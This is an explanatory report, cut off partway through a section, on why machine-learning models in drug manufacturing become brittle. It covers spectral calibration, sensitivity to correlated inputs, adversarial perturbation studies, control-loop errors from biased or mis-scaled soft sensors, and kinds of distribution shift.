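# Brittle machine-learning models in drug manufacturing: shifting production data, test coverage, drift detection and retraining

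## Machine-learning models in drug manufacturing and how they are validated

Machine-learning models in drug manufacturing are mathematical functions whose parameters come from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Manufacturers use them to estimate product quality during production, adjust equipment and pick out defective units. The older practice is to finish a batch, send a few samples to a laboratory and wait for the results. A model produces a result within seconds, and can do so even for material that no laboratory will test.

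All of this falls under good manufacturing practice (GMP), the legally enforced rules for making medicines of consistent quality. GMP requires manufacturers to show that a system works before relying on it. A model is brittle if it passes this check but goes badly wrong later, for example when a supplier delivers a slightly different powder or a technician replaces a lamp.

### A tablet line and a cell-culture tank

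*Impact of Vertical Blender Unit Parameters on Subsequent Process Parameters* (Kreiser, Wabel and Wagner, 2022) describes Pfizer's continuous tablet line in Freiburg, Germany. Each raw material has its own feeder, in which screws push powder out of a hopper while a scale tracks how fast the hopper loses weight. The powders fall into a vertical blender. A valve at the bottom opens and closes to keep the mass of powder inside constant, and the blend runs down a chute into the feed frame, the part of the tablet press that fills the moulds.

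A near-infrared (NIR) probe in the feed frame shines light on the powder and records a spectrum, which shows how much light is reflected at each wavelength. Drug molecules absorb some wavelengths more than others, so the spectrum depends on drug content, but it is also affected by moisture, particle size and packing. At Freiburg, the probe records one spectrum every four seconds from roughly 150 to 200 mg of blend. The tablets in this trial weighed 600 mg and contained saccharin in place of a drug. A model estimates content from each spectrum. If the estimate is outside its limits, a gate can divert the affected tablets to waste.

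Vertex Pharmaceuticals uses near-infrared (NIR) models in a more limited role on its line for Trikafta, a tablet with three active ingredients. McDermott (2023), in *Process Analytical Technology (PAT) Model Lifecycle Management*, reports nine models on the line. They trigger a warning when an ingredient falls outside 95 to 105% of its target, but the line segregates material when the feeders' weight records show that it is out of specification.

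Models can also steer the feeders. At a workshop of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a member of its staff, Tian (2026), in *AI/ML*, worked through a case in which a small neural network predicts the drug concentration at the end of the line from concentrations at the feeder outlet. An optimiser then looks for the feeder settings that minimise

J = Σ (target − predicted concentration)² + ρ Σ (change in feeder setting)²

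over the next several time steps. The weight ρ sets how strongly the controller avoids abrupt adjustments. After a change of target the concentration settled in 85 seconds, against 183 and 288 seconds under two versions of a conventional controller. The line was a digital one, built from data on how long powder stays in the equipment, so these are simulation results.

One requirement for releasing pressed tablets is that they dissolve at the right speed, which takes a slow laboratory test to establish. Li (2016) presented a Vertex model that predicts dissolution from the hardness, thickness and weight of the tablets, the particle size of the granules, and the water and drug content of the blend. The model is a soft sensor, meaning that it uses other measurements to estimate a quantity that isn't measured directly in real time. Its values for water and drug content come from NIR measurements,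 so errors in those measurements can carry over into the dissolution estimate.

Cameras with image classifiers can also inspect finished units, although the examples here concern injectable medicines more than tablets. *Vision Inspection Using Machine Learning/Artificial Intelligence*, from the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE), describes a team that trained a neural network on saved images of freeze-dried vials, many of which the inspection machines had already rejected, to separate true rejects from false ones. False rejects are costly. Conventional inspection algorithms often produce a significant number of them, according to *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing*, a paper from the industry's international association, IFPMA.

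Protein drugs come from living cells and are made in quite different equipment. Typically, the cells grow for days in a stirred tank and consume glucose. An operator can draw a sample once or twice a day and put it through an analyser, and a Raman probe allows glucose to be estimated every few minutes between samples. The probe sends laser light into the broth and records the small shifts in wavelength of the scattered light, and a model converts that spectrum into a glucose concentration. A pump can then add glucose in response. The Raman model is also a soft sensor, and a wrong estimate can cause the pump to starve or overfeed the culture before anyone draws the next sample.

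### How widely manufacturers use them

Few figures show how widely drug manufacturers use machine learning. CHEManager (2025) reports an ISPE survey of 19 digital technologies in which machine learning and other artificial intelligence (AI) had the most pilot projects but relatively few implementations, small or large. Counts of regulatory submissions with AI components have risen, but they cover all of drug development, including clinical trials, and do not show how many concern a production line. *Regulatory Perspectives for AI/ML Implementation in Pharmaceutical GMP Environments* gives one such submission in 2016 and 132 in 2021, and FDA cited more than 500 since 2016 when it announced its draft guidance on AI in January 2025.

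Whether the spectral models on tablet lines count as machine learning depends on the definition. They are mostly linear, and a plant chemist may never have called them AI, but they get their parameters from data, as neural networks do. They are also well past the pilot stage. McDermott mentions one that went into production in 2019 and was still performing well in 2023. It is less clear how far neural-network control has progressed. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence in Drug Manufacturing* (2023) says several manufacturers had already reported advanced process control that combines AI with knowledge of the process, but gives no number. According to IFPMA, most current manufacturing applications use "locked" algorithms, whose parameters stay fixed during use.

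### Calibration and prediction error

Chemists use a calibration model to convert a spectrometer's light measurements into milligrams of drug. To build the model, a chemist starts with samples that are made to differ in drug content. The chemist records a spectrum of each sample, then measures the same sample by a reference method, a slower laboratory measurement whose result is treated as the true value. For drug content, the reference method is often high-performance liquid chromatography (HPLC), which separates the ingredients and measures each one. Ultraviolet-visible light absorption can also be used. *Process Analytical Technology Tools for Monitoring Pharmaceutical Unit Operations* describes two studies that used it to check near-infrared (NIR) probes in a feed frame.

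Software then fits the relation between spectra and reference values, usually by partial least squares (PLS). A spectrum has readings at hundreds of wavelengths, most of which rise and fall together. PLS combines these readings into a few weighted sums chosen to vary with the reference values, then uses ordinary linear regression on those sums to predict the content.

Before the model uses a Trikafta spectrum, Vertex smooths it and rescales it to a common mean and spread, which suppresses differences in overall brightness from packing or particle size. After a final centring step, the model uses only two bands, 1245–1415 nm and 1480–1970 nm. The chemist made each of these choices based on the samples available at the time.

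The common measure of a calibration model's accuracy is the root-mean-square error of prediction (RMSEP). It compares predictions with reference values on n samples that played no part in the fitting:

RMSEP = √[ Σ (prediction − reference)² / n ]

Five invented samples, with drug content as a percentage of target, show the arithmetic.

| Sample | Reference | Prediction | Error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
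| 1 | 96.0 | 97.0 | +1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 98.0 | 98.5 | +0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 100.0 | 100.5 | +0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 101.0 | 100.0 | −1.0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 104.0 | 103.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |

The squared errors add up to 2.75. Dividing by five gives 0.55, and the square root of that is 0.74, so the model's typical error is about three quarters of a percentage point. Part of that may come from the reference method's own error. Models that sort units into classes, such as "accept" and "reject", need other measures, chiefly the share of defective units they catch and the share of good units they pass.

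### Three data sets, and two meanings of "validation"

Developers use training data to fit the model's parameters, tuning data to compare candidate models (for instance, PLS with three weighted sums against PLS with six), and test data only to judge the finished model. This separation guards against overfitting, in which a model reproduces accidental details of its training data and then does poorly on new data. Murray, Lange and colleagues (2023) warn in *Advancing algorithmic drug product development* that an overfitted model will not give reliable predictions once in use. They write about designing formulations, but the same statistics apply on a production line.

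Machine-learning texts usually call the tuning data a "validation set", which causes confusion in a drug plant. Under GMP, validation means documented proof that a system is fit for its intended use, which takes far more work than choosing between candidate models. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance, says in a footnote that the agency does not use the word for tuning. Tian's slides, which carry a disclaimer that they do not represent FDA's views, nonetheless show the neural network's data split into 70% training, 15% "validation" and 15% testing.

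PIC/S's *Annex 22* is a proposed addition to the EU's GMP guide for AI models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The European Commission (2025) published a consultation draft that July. The draft's glossary keeps the machine-learning meaning of "validation dataset" but adds "(in AI)" to the term.

Vertex's procedure is an example of validation in the GMP sense. The model must first correctly classify a challenge set of laboratory-analysed samples with typical, low and high drug content. Vertex then tests it on hundreds more samples covering a wider range, with HPLC as the reference. The third test runs the model on all earlier production data, tens of thousands of spectra that include differences between lots and batches. Documentation and installation follow.

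### How much rides on the model

How much harm a given RMSEP can do depends on what the model is used for. FDA therefore proposes that a company first state the question the model helps to answer, and then its context of use, meaning what the model does and what other evidence bears on that question. The company then assesses model risk, which combines two ratings. Model influence is the weight of the model's output relative to the other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the outcome of a wrong decision would be, regardless of the model's part in it.

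FDA's manufacturing example is a camera system that checks the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug. The decision consequence is high because fill volume is a critical quality attribute, a measurable property that must stay within limits for the medicine to be safe and effective. But the manufacturer also measures the volume of a sample of vials from each batch before release, so the model's influence is low and its risk is medium. In a clinical example in the same draft, a model alone determines which patients go home without overnight monitoring for a life-threatening reaction, and FDA rates its influence, consequence and risk as high.

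The rating then determines how much evidence the company needs. Where model risk is high, FDA asks for stricter acceptance criteria and fuller documentation. These go in a plan, which the company carries out and reports on before anyone decides whether the model is adequate. If it is not, the company may improve the model or add other evidence so that less depends on it. In either case, responsibility for the product does not shift to the software. *FDA official offers tips on leveraging AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports on a talk in which Tina Kiang, an FDA official, stressed that the plant's quality control unit determines how people use the output.

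Model risk in this sense is a poor indicator of a model's quality, because an unreliable model backed by a sound laboratory check can rate lower than an excellent model used alone. This seems a reasonable way to allocate effort, provided that the check is independent. Tian rates the feeder controller's influence as medium because an NIR measurement monitors the blend downstream. But that measurement relies on its own calibration model, and a change in the powder could also make that model inaccurate.

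### What brittleness means

Brittleness is a model's tendency to make large errors after small or ordinary changes in its input or surroundings. FDA describes a similar problem when it warns that AI models may be "highly sensitive to variations or changes in model inputs". Failure on a different drug would not count as brittleness, because a model is expected to be reliable only within the range of its training data, as Murray and colleagues point out. But a plant's routine variation can fall outside that range. For example, a new lot of filler can meet every purchasing specification and still produce spectra unlike any in the calibration set. Such a difference between development data and data in use is called distribution shift.

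A large average error is a different defect from brittleness. A model that is always about two percentage points off is imprecise, but a plant can allow for that by setting tighter limits. A brittle model may have a very small average error. Suppose 499 samples in a test have errors like those of the five in the table, and one sample from an unusual lot is off by six points. The RMSEP rises only from 0.74 to 0.79. If production then switches to that lot, every estimate may be six points off, and a blend at 94% of target could read as 100%.

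Brittleness is also different from a software fault. A software fault is a departure from the program's design, such as a wrong unit or a corrupted file, and a programmer who finds it can correct it. A brittle model's code runs as its developers intended, and the same spectrum produces the same wrong result every time. For example, during trial runs at Vertex, a newly installed model flagged samples as out of range that HPLC showed to be within specification. The calibration set had not contained enough variation, so Vertex had to add samples and adjust the wavelength range before the model was usable.

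## How a small change in input becomes a large error

The size of a brittle model's error depends on how far the input has moved and how strongly the output responds. The ratio of the two changes is the model's local sensitivity:

local sensitivity = change in output ÷ change in input

Suppose the reading at one wavelength rises by 0.01 absorbance units (absorbance measures how much light the sample absorbs) and the estimated drug content rises by 0.5 percentage points. The local sensitivity is then 50 percentage points per absorbance unit. It is called "local" because the ratio can differ from one spectrum to another. A model needs some sensitivity to measure drug content, but sensitivity becomes a weakness when the output also responds strongly to things other than the drug.

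### A linear calibration with two wavelengths

Once fitted, a PLS model consists of a constant plus one coefficient b for each wavelength reading x:

estimate = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₚxₚ

Now let something other than the drug change the readings by d₁, d₂ and so on. Subtracting the old estimate from the new one removes the constant and the original readings, which leaves

error = b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + … + bₚdₚ

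So the error is the coefficient vector multiplied by d, the part of the disturbance that remains after smoothing and rescaling. The error is the same size for a weak tablet as for a strong one, but it depends heavily on the pattern of the disturbance across the wavelengths.

A hypothetical model shows how much the pattern matters. It uses absorbance readings at two wavelengths so close together that the readings are nearly identical. Its coefficients are +200 and −199, in percent of label claim (the drug content stated on the label) per absorbance unit.

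| Change at first wavelength | Change at second wavelength | Calculation | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.005 | +0.005 | 1.000 − 0.995 | +0.005 |
| +0.005 | none | 1.000 − 0 | +1.0 |
| +0.005 | −0.005 | 1.000 + 0.995 | +1.995 |

The error in the top row is too small for anyone to notice. In the middle row, half of the disturbance is gone, but the error is 200 times larger. If the upper limit is 105%, a good tablet at 104.5% now reads 105.5% and is discarded. If the error has the opposite sign, a bad tablet at 105.5% reads 104.5% and passes.

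Large opposite coefficients can be useful. The model's sum, 200x₁ − 199x₂, equals 200(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, so the model mainly measures the difference between the two readings. If the drug absorbs slightly more at the first wavelength, this difference follows the drug, while a background that raises both readings equally cancels out. Raman models also have to separate a small signal from a large background. *RamanBench* (2026) explains that in a watery sample, the informative peaks sit on top of a much larger contribution from the water. But when a model relies on a small difference, anything else that changes the difference also changes the model's estimate of the amount of drug.

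### Why correlated wavelengths produce large coefficients

Suppose the two readings were equal in every calibration sample. If x is the shared reading, 200x − 199x and 0.5x + 0.5x both equal x. Any two coefficients that add up to 1 therefore fit the samples equally well, but they can give very different estimates on new data in which the readings differ. If only the reading at the first wavelength changes by 0.005, the estimate moves by 1.0 point with coefficients of 200 and −199, but by only 0.0025 points with coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5.

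Real readings are never exactly equal, so the coefficients in ordinary regression depend on the small differences between the readings, which are partly noise. If two inputs have correlation r, the variance of each fitted coefficient is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be without the correlation. At r = 0.9999 that factor is about 5,000, which makes the coefficients' typical error about 71 times larger. A chemist who repeated the calibration with fresh samples might get coefficients of −150 and +151 with almost the same fit.

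*RamanBench* reports that neighbouring channels in a spectrum are strongly correlated because a single vibrational band covers many of them. PLS limits the error this can cause by using only a few weighted sums of the readings, which mostly leave out patterns that hardly varied among the calibration samples. Each extra sum lets in more of these patterns, which improves the fit to the calibration samples but tends to make the coefficients larger. Two versions of a model can therefore have nearly the same RMSEP but quite different sensitivities to small changes in input.

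One remedy is to make large coefficients costly during fitting. If the chemist adds independent random noise with standard deviation σ to every calibration reading, the expected squared error of a linear model increases by

σ²(b₁² + b₂² + … + bₚ²)

With σ = 0.005, this penalty is about 2 for the pair +200 and −199 and almost zero for the pair 0.5 and 0.5. A fit that minimises the total keeps the large coefficients only if they reduce the error in the estimates by more than they increase the penalty.

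### Chance correlation

A calibration with moderate coefficients can still go wrong if it measures the wrong substance. Take an invented 100 mg tablet with 20 mg of drug, 70 mg of filler and 10 mg of binder, which holds the tablet together. For the calibration, a chemist makes tablets with 18 to 22 mg of drug and adjusts the filler to keep the weight at 100 mg. Every extra milligram of drug then comes with one milligram less of filler. A model could ignore the drug's own absorption and use the filler instead:

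drug = 90 mg − filler

The rule is correct for every calibration tablet. But then a production tablet contains 1 mg too much binder and 1 mg too little filler. It still contains 20 mg of drug, but the model estimates 90 − 69 = 21 mg, or 105% of label claim. A 1% change in the tablet's composition causes an error of five percentage points.

Chemists call this chance correlation, although in this example the recipe for the calibration tablets caused it. *Robust calibration design in the pharmaceutical quantitative measurements with near-infrared (NIR) spectroscopy* (Cheney, Berry and colleagues, 2008), a study with FDA co-authors, tested its effect on models for tablet drug content. The researchers built two PLS models, each from a different set of calibration tablets. The drug's concentration was strongly correlated with the concentrations of the inactive ingredients (excipients) in one set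 and less strongly in the other. They then ran both models on placebo tablets and on tablets that varied in excipient content, hardness and particle size.

The model from the correlated set showed a strong relation between spectra and drug content, but that relation did not come from the drug alone. Cheney and colleagues concluded that the two models captured intrinsically different sources of variation, and they proposed diagnostic tools to check whether a calibration responds to the right chemical. This experiment is the most directly relevant to a tablet line because it used NIR spectra of tablets and the kinds of variation that occur in a plant. It also shows that poorly chosen calibration samples are enough to make an ordinary linear model brittle. Adding more tablets with the same correlations would not have helped, and a test set of such tablets would have hidden the fault.

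### Neural networks and accept/reject limits

In a common neural network design, each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Close to any one spectrum, such a network behaves like a linear model whose coefficients depend on which units are active. A small change in the spectrum can switch a unit on or off, which changes the coefficients. Sensitivities also multiply from layer to layer. If each of three layers triples a disturbance, the output moves by 27 times the original amount. Layers can also shrink disturbances, so a deeper network is not necessarily more sensitive. Because the coefficients vary between spectra, a developer has to measure the sensitivity at many points, and the training data do little to constrain it in regions with few samples.

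An accept/reject limit adds a jump at the end. Away from the limit, a small error in the estimate changes nothing. At the limit, it reverses the decision. For a linear model, the smallest change at one wavelength that flips the decision is

distance from the limit ÷ size of the coefficient

In the two-wavelength example, a tablet at 104.5% is 0.5 points below the 105% limit, so a change of 0.0025 absorbance units at the first wavelength is enough to move the prediction to the limit. A tablet at 100% would need a change ten times as large. The same model can therefore be reliable when a process runs in the middle of its range and brittle near the limits, where its decisions matter most. A classifier that sorts units into types has many such limits, in the form of boundaries between types, and its developers may not know how close ordinary samples lie to them.

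### Experiments that search for harmful disturbances

Researchers can measure how large a model's errors get by searching for the small input change that causes the largest error. The method comes from computer security, where the altered inputs are called adversarial examples. Even if no one is attacking the plant, the results are a useful estimate of the worst case.

*Defense against adversarial spectroscopic attacks* (Smith, Liu and Simpson, 2019) used Raman spectra of clopidogrel bisulfate, a drug that prevents blood clots. The drug can crystallise in two forms, and a classifier had to tell Form I, Form II and the empty background apart. The data set had 252 spectra, 84 for each class, with 1,340 channels per spectrum. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard method, reduced each spectrum to two numbers that separated the three classes well.

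Smith and colleagues then added a computed pattern to a Form I spectrum. The pattern was spread over the whole spectrum, with an amplitude of about 12% of the original, and it moved the result to the centre of the Form II class. At roughly 60% of the pattern's full strength, the calculated probability of Form II was already above 95%. The altered spectrum still looked much like Form I to the eye. The model was not a neural network, so this kind of brittleness does not require one. The high probability deserves less weight because the calculation assumed that the readings were normally distributed and uncorrelated. The spectra came from a laboratory microscope, and the pattern was added digitally.

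The same research group later used the adversarial idea during training. In *Spectral classification by generative adversarial linear discriminant analysis*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues report that this made a linear classifier more accurate at telling crystal forms apart by Raman spectroscopy.

Artificial peaks in a spectrum can cause a model to make errors, just as a spread-out pattern can. In *Vibrational Spectroscopy Can Be Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Osadchy and colleagues (2024) present SynPat, a method that adds peaks generated by a physical model to Raman and infrared spectra. They tested conventional models and deep neural networks on classification and on estimating quantities, and all were vulnerable. Human experts found these peaks harder to spot than the disturbances made by earlier methods. Pharmacy is one of the intended applications, but the researchers did not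 test a production line. The shape of the disturbance is relevant to a plant because an unfamiliar ingredient or contaminant also adds peaks.

Outside the pharmaceutical industry, Zhuo, Shardt and Ge (2022) tested whether changing a single measurement could make a classifier give a wrong answer, in *One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense*. Their main data came from the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant used as a benchmark. The classifier had to recognise normal operation and 21 faults from readings such as temperatures and flows. A deep neural network classified 75.8% of the test samples correctly. For each of these samples, the researchers looked for one variable whose change would produce a wrong answer. Changes of up to 10% caused errors on 36.5% of these samples, and changes of up to 20% caused errors on 62.6%.

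Two older kinds of classifier withstood small changes somewhat better but were less accurate, classifying only about 57% of the test samples correctly before any changes. On a second data set, 1,941 records of surface defects on steel plates, all three classifiers were more accurate and harder to mislead.

Zhuo and colleagues also mapped the boundaries between fault types. Samples of a fault that the network recognised with confidence lay deep inside a wide region, while samples of an uncertain fault lay in a narrow strip, where a small change in either direction would put them in another fault's region. Sensitivity also varied between inputs. For one fault, the slope along one variable was ten times the slope along another. Such a map would show an engineer which sensors need the closest attention, which an overall accuracy figure doesn't show.

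The last study concerns a soft sensor that estimates how much fuel an engine has injected. In *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications*, Wong, Schneider and colleagues (2020) trained a small network with 32 hidden units on 20,000 data points and tested it on 1,000 others. They measured mean relative error, the average of each error divided by the true quantity. Based on the noise they had seen in the sensors, they allowed each reading in one sensor's time series to change by up to 1%, and the single reading from another sensor by up to 0.1%.

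| Training method | Undisturbed | Random noise | Worst disturbance found | Proven upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.61% | 8.76% | 43.88% | 45.63% |
| With random noise added | 6.79% | 7.86% | 33.38% | 35.07% |
| Against the worst case | 10.78% | 10.89% | 16.40% | 16.51% |

With standard training, the worst disturbance within the assumed sensor noise raised the error from 6.61% to 43.88%. Small injections account for much of this error. It reached 119% in the lowest fifth of the range and about 15% in the highest fifth, and the same absolute error gives a larger relative error when the quantity is small. The bounds in the last column are unusual and valuable because the network was small enough for Wong and colleagues to calculate, for every test sample, an error that no disturbance within the limits could exceed.

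Training against the worst case cut the damage by more than half, but it raised the sensor's error on undisturbed data from 6.61% to 10.78%. Requiring robustness only for large injections, where accuracy mattered most, gave a better trade-off. For those injections, the proven bound on the error fell from 17.78% to 10.69%, while the ordinary error rose only from 2.7% to about 3%. A drug maker could similarly require robustness only near a specification limit, though none of these studies tried this on a medicine.

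### Whether harmful disturbances occur by accident

An engineer may object that nobody in a tablet plant is searching for the worst possible disturbance, and that it will almost never arise by accident. The evidence supports this objection for random noise. Noise of the same permitted size raised the fuel sensor's error only to 8.76%. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) also found that, in models of a nuclear heat exchanger, random changes almost never caused the failures that a deliberate search produced.

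This is because random noise makes some terms in the error formula push the estimate up and others push it down, so they largely cancel. With p coefficients of equal size, the typical error grows with √p, while the worst case grows with p. For the 1,340 channels of a clopidogrel spectrum, the worst-case error would be about 37 times the typical error.

However, much of the disturbance to a spectrum in a plant is not random in this sense. A change in powder packing, temperature or ingredients moves many neighbouring readings together in a fixed pattern. In an invented example, a model uses 100 wavelengths, 50 with a coefficient of +10 and 50 with a coefficient of −10, and each reading is disturbed by 0.005 units.

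| Pattern of the disturbance | Error in points |
|---|---|
| Upward at all 100 wavelengths | 0 |
| Up or down at random | about 0.5, in either direction |
| Upward at the 50 wavelengths with positive coefficients | 2.5 |
| Upward at the positive and downward at the negative ones | 5.0 |

Even without an attacker, a filler will produce the 2.5-point error if it absorbs in the same band as the drug and the positive coefficients lie together in that band. Averaging 25 spectra cuts random noise to a fifth of that in a single spectrum, but it does not reduce an error caused by a new lot of filler, because that error is the same in all 25.

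The harm is also hard to judge from how much a spectrum has changed. Qin (2026) tested this in a preprint, *Validating Spectral Quality Measures as Proxies for Task Performance*, using Raman spectra of bacteria, sugar mixtures and minerals, none of them pharmaceutical. Qin distorted the baseline, added two kinds of noise, shifted the whole spectrum along its axis and stretched that axis unevenly, each at eight strengths. For each disturbance, Qin compared the change in the spectrum with the loss of accuracy in the analysis.

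The comparison covered thirteen measures of spectral change, and none was best on all three tasks. On the bacteria task, when the classifier had been fitted to undisturbed spectra, a measure of how far intensity had moved along the axis tracked the loss of accuracy better than the usual mean squared error. After Qin refitted the classifier to disturbed spectra, mean squared error tracked the loss better. The harm therefore depends on both the disturbance and the model. To find out how a tilted baseline affects its drug estimate, a plant has to run tilted spectra through its own model.

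The worst-case figures are best read as upper limits, so 43.88% does not predict how an engine sensor will perform in service, let alone a tablet model. But the random-noise result is too optimistic as a forecast, because it leaves out the coordinated changes that plants do produce. A fair test would use disturbances that engineers have measured on the production line, and the published perturbation studies include almost none for medicines.

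### A biased sensor in a control loop

When a model only displays its estimate, an error stays on the screen until someone acts on it. A controller acts at once. Suppose a soft sensor reads 2 points high:

displayed value = true value + 2

If the blend is at its target of 100%, the display shows 102%. The controller then turns down the drug feeder until the display shows 100%, which leaves the blend at 98%. A better controller would only hold the product more exactly at 2 points below target.

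Because the controller keeps the displayed value flat at its 100% target, an operator doesn't see the deviation that could otherwise prompt them to send a sample to the laboratory. Only a measurement that doesn't rely on the same model, such as HPLC on the tablets or the feeders' weight records, can reveal the error. A Raman sensor in a cell culture can fail in the same way. If it reads 1 g/L high and the glucose target is 2 g/L, the pump will hold glucose at 1 g/L.

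*Evaluation of a Combined MHE-NMPC Approach to Handle Plant-Model Mismatch* (Huang, Sheriff and colleagues, 2021) simulated a related failure in a tablet press. The controller regulated tablet weight, production rate, the force of a preliminary compression and tensile strength (the tablet's resistance to breaking). A strength test destroys the tablet and takes too long for second-by-second control, so a soft sensor estimated strength instead. The sensor's equations were written for powder containing 0.2% silica, an additive that helps it flow. In the simulation, the silica content rose to 0.35% for 400 seconds and later fell to 0.05% for another 400.

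The controller returned the three quantities measured directly every second to their targets, because it could compare its predictions with the measurements and correct for the difference. It could not do this for tensile strength, which stayed off target. When Huang and colleagues let the software continuously re-estimate the silica content from the other measurements, tensile strength also returned to its target.

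In another of their simulations, the software re-estimated three uncertain properties of the powder and the press. When only those three differed from the model, control was about as good as with a perfect model. When six properties differed, the strength drifted off target again. Even this test was fairly easy, because the simulated press used the same equations as the controller's model with different numbers, and a real press may also depart from the equations.

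### A wrong gain in a control loop

A controller also needs to know how strongly the process responds to an adjustment. This is the gain, for instance the change in drug content per unit of feeder speed. A simple controller measures the error, which is the target minus the present value, and divides it by the gain it assumes:

adjustment = error ÷ assumed gain

The process then moves by its true gain times the adjustment. Subtracting that movement from the present error gives the error at the next step:

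next error = error − true gain × (error ÷ assumed gain)

next error = (1 − true gain ÷ assumed gain) × error

Starting with an error of 2 points, the outcome depends only on the ratio of the true gain to the assumed gain.

| True gain ÷ assumed gain | Multiplier | Error over the next four steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1.9 | −0.9 | −1.80, +1.62, −1.46, +1.31 |
| 2.1 | −1.1 | −2.20, +2.42, −2.66, +2.93 |

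At a ratio of 1, one adjustment removes the error. At 1.9, the controller overshoots every time, but each swing is 10% smaller than the one before, so the process slowly settles. At 2.1, each swing is 10% larger, and the controller itself drives the product out of its limits. The true gain is only about a tenth higher at 2.1 than at 1.9, so a powder that responds a little more strongly than last month's could make a poor controller unstable.

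This calculation should include the sensor's sensitivity. If the sensor shows 1.1 points for every true change of 1 point, the apparent process gain is 10% too large, and a ratio of 1.9 becomes 2.09. A gain error like this can keep the process from settling at all, whereas a constant bias changes the point where it settles.

Engineers protect against this by making only part of the calculated adjustment. With half-size steps, a ratio of 2.1 gives a multiplier of 1 − 1.05 = −0.05, and the error almost vanishes after one step. When the assumed gain is correct, half-size steps make the controller slower, because half of the error remains after each step. The penalty on abrupt adjustments in Tian's predictive controller has a similar purpose. The derivation also assumes that each adjustment takes full effect before the next. On a tablet line, powder takes time to travel from the feeder to the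 probe, and a controller that does not allow for this delay becomes unstable at lower ratios.

When a controller relies on a neural network, the gain it assumes is the slope of the network's predictions, which ordinary accuracy tests do not measure. If a network predicts half a point too low at one feeder setting and half a point too high at a setting one unit higher, both errors may look acceptable, but the gain between the two settings is wrong by a full point per unit. If the true gain is 1, the controller uses 2.

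### The neural-network controller presented by FDA

*Advanced control of continuous pharmaceutical manufacturing processes* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Computers & Chemical Engineering*) describes the controller that Tian presented in June 2026. The controller is meant for direct compression, in which a line blends powders and presses them into tablets without first turning them into granules. The network has two layers. The simulated line represents the equipment as a series of stirred tanks, which reproduces how powder spreads out as it passes through.

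The researchers compared it with two versions of a PID controller, the standard industrial type, which responds to the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. In one scenario they raised or lowered the target concentration, and in the other they disturbed the input. The slides give these results for changes of 50%. Rise time is the time taken to go from 10% to 90% of the change in target.

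| Controller | Overshoot after change of target | Rise time | Largest deviation after disturbance | Time to return within 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0% | 58 s | 1.56% | 0 s |
| PID, version 1 | 0% | 117 s | 37.1% | 486 s |
| PID, version 2 | 46.9% | 58 s | 4.4% | 190 s |

The network's recovery time is zero because the concentration never left the 2% band. Version 2 of the PID controller rose just as fast as the network but overshot by almost half, and version 1 avoided the overshoot by responding slowly. The network was clearly better than either on this simulated line. It is less certain how much of its advantage would remain against a more carefully tuned PID controller, since two versions cover only a small part of what such controllers can do.

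According to an earlier poster by Zhao, Tian and colleagues, *Development of an Artificial Intelligence Based Predictive Controller*, the digital line provided the data for training, tuning and testing the network. A larger reservation is therefore that the 15% of the data set aside for testing in Tian's slides came from the same simulated equipment as the 70% used for training. The test shows that the network had learned the simulation well. Using the same simulated equipment also means that the assumed gain was probably close to the true one throughout, which is the easy case in the table of ratios.

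Neither scenario tests the controller on a line that responds differently from the one it was trained on, or with a measured concentration above the true one. The results also don't show how the controller handles real powder. European Pharmaceutical Review's *AI framework could enhance continuous manufacturing, say FDA researchers* reports two further reservations from the researchers: the model would still need to be assessed for real-time control, and the industry has no standard way to verify and validate neural networks.

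The design's main safeguard is the separate NIR measurement of the blend, which triggers the line to divert bad material. If a wrong gain made the concentration swing, the NIR probe should detect it, provided its own calibration still held, and the line would lose the material instead of releasing it.

Researchers can check at least part of the simulation against a real line. *Development and Use of a Residence Time Distribution (RTD) Model Control Strategy* describes a model of a direct compression line that also treats the blenders as stirred tanks, two in series with a delay. The developers measured how long powder stayed in the equipment under 20 combinations of blender speed and flow rate. They then changed the drug concentration in steps and compared the model's predictions with laboratory results for 54 tablets. The root mean square error of prediction was 1.4%. It is reasonable to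 train a controller on a simulation checked this way, within the range of conditions the developers tested.

An easy next test would be to keep the trained network fixed and change the digital line around it, for example by shortening the powder's stay in the blender or adding 2 points to the measured concentration. *Realistic process simulator for control strategy evaluation* (2026) presents a tablet-line simulator for this kind of test, designed to assess the robustness of control strategies as well as their performance.

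## How production data come to differ from the data a model learned from

Ordinary events in a plant, such as a new delivery of powder or a week of humid weather, cause most of the disturbances that expose a brittle model. Some of these events alter the model's inputs, and an engineer can detect them by comparing new spectra with old ones. Others change the correct answer but not the inputs, and only a laboratory measurement can reveal them.

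### Three kinds of shift

X is the model's input, such as a spectrum, and Y is the true answer, such as the drug content. P(X) describes how often each spectrum occurs, and P(Y) describes how often each drug content occurs. P(Y|X) describes how often each drug content occurs among samples with the same spectrum.

In covariate shift, the plant starts to produce different spectra, so P(X) changes, but each spectrum still corresponds to the same drug content, so P(Y|X) does not. In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes because the same spectrum comes to correspond to a different drug content. In label shift, the mix of outcomes, P(Y), changes, but P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, a worn machine may make defective vials more common while the distribution of images within each class, defective or acceptable, stays the same.

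The three kinds overlap more than their names suggest. Take an invented camera that flags 95% of defective vials and 5% of good ones.

| Vials that are defective | Vials the camera flags | Flagged vials that are defective |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% | 16% |
| 10% | 14% | 68% |

A flagged vial is now about four times as likely to be defective as before, although the camera and the appearance of defects have not changed. The change in the defect rate, P(Y), has therefore changed P(Y|X), the probability that a vial is defective given its image. It has also changed P(X), the distribution of images, because more images now show defects.

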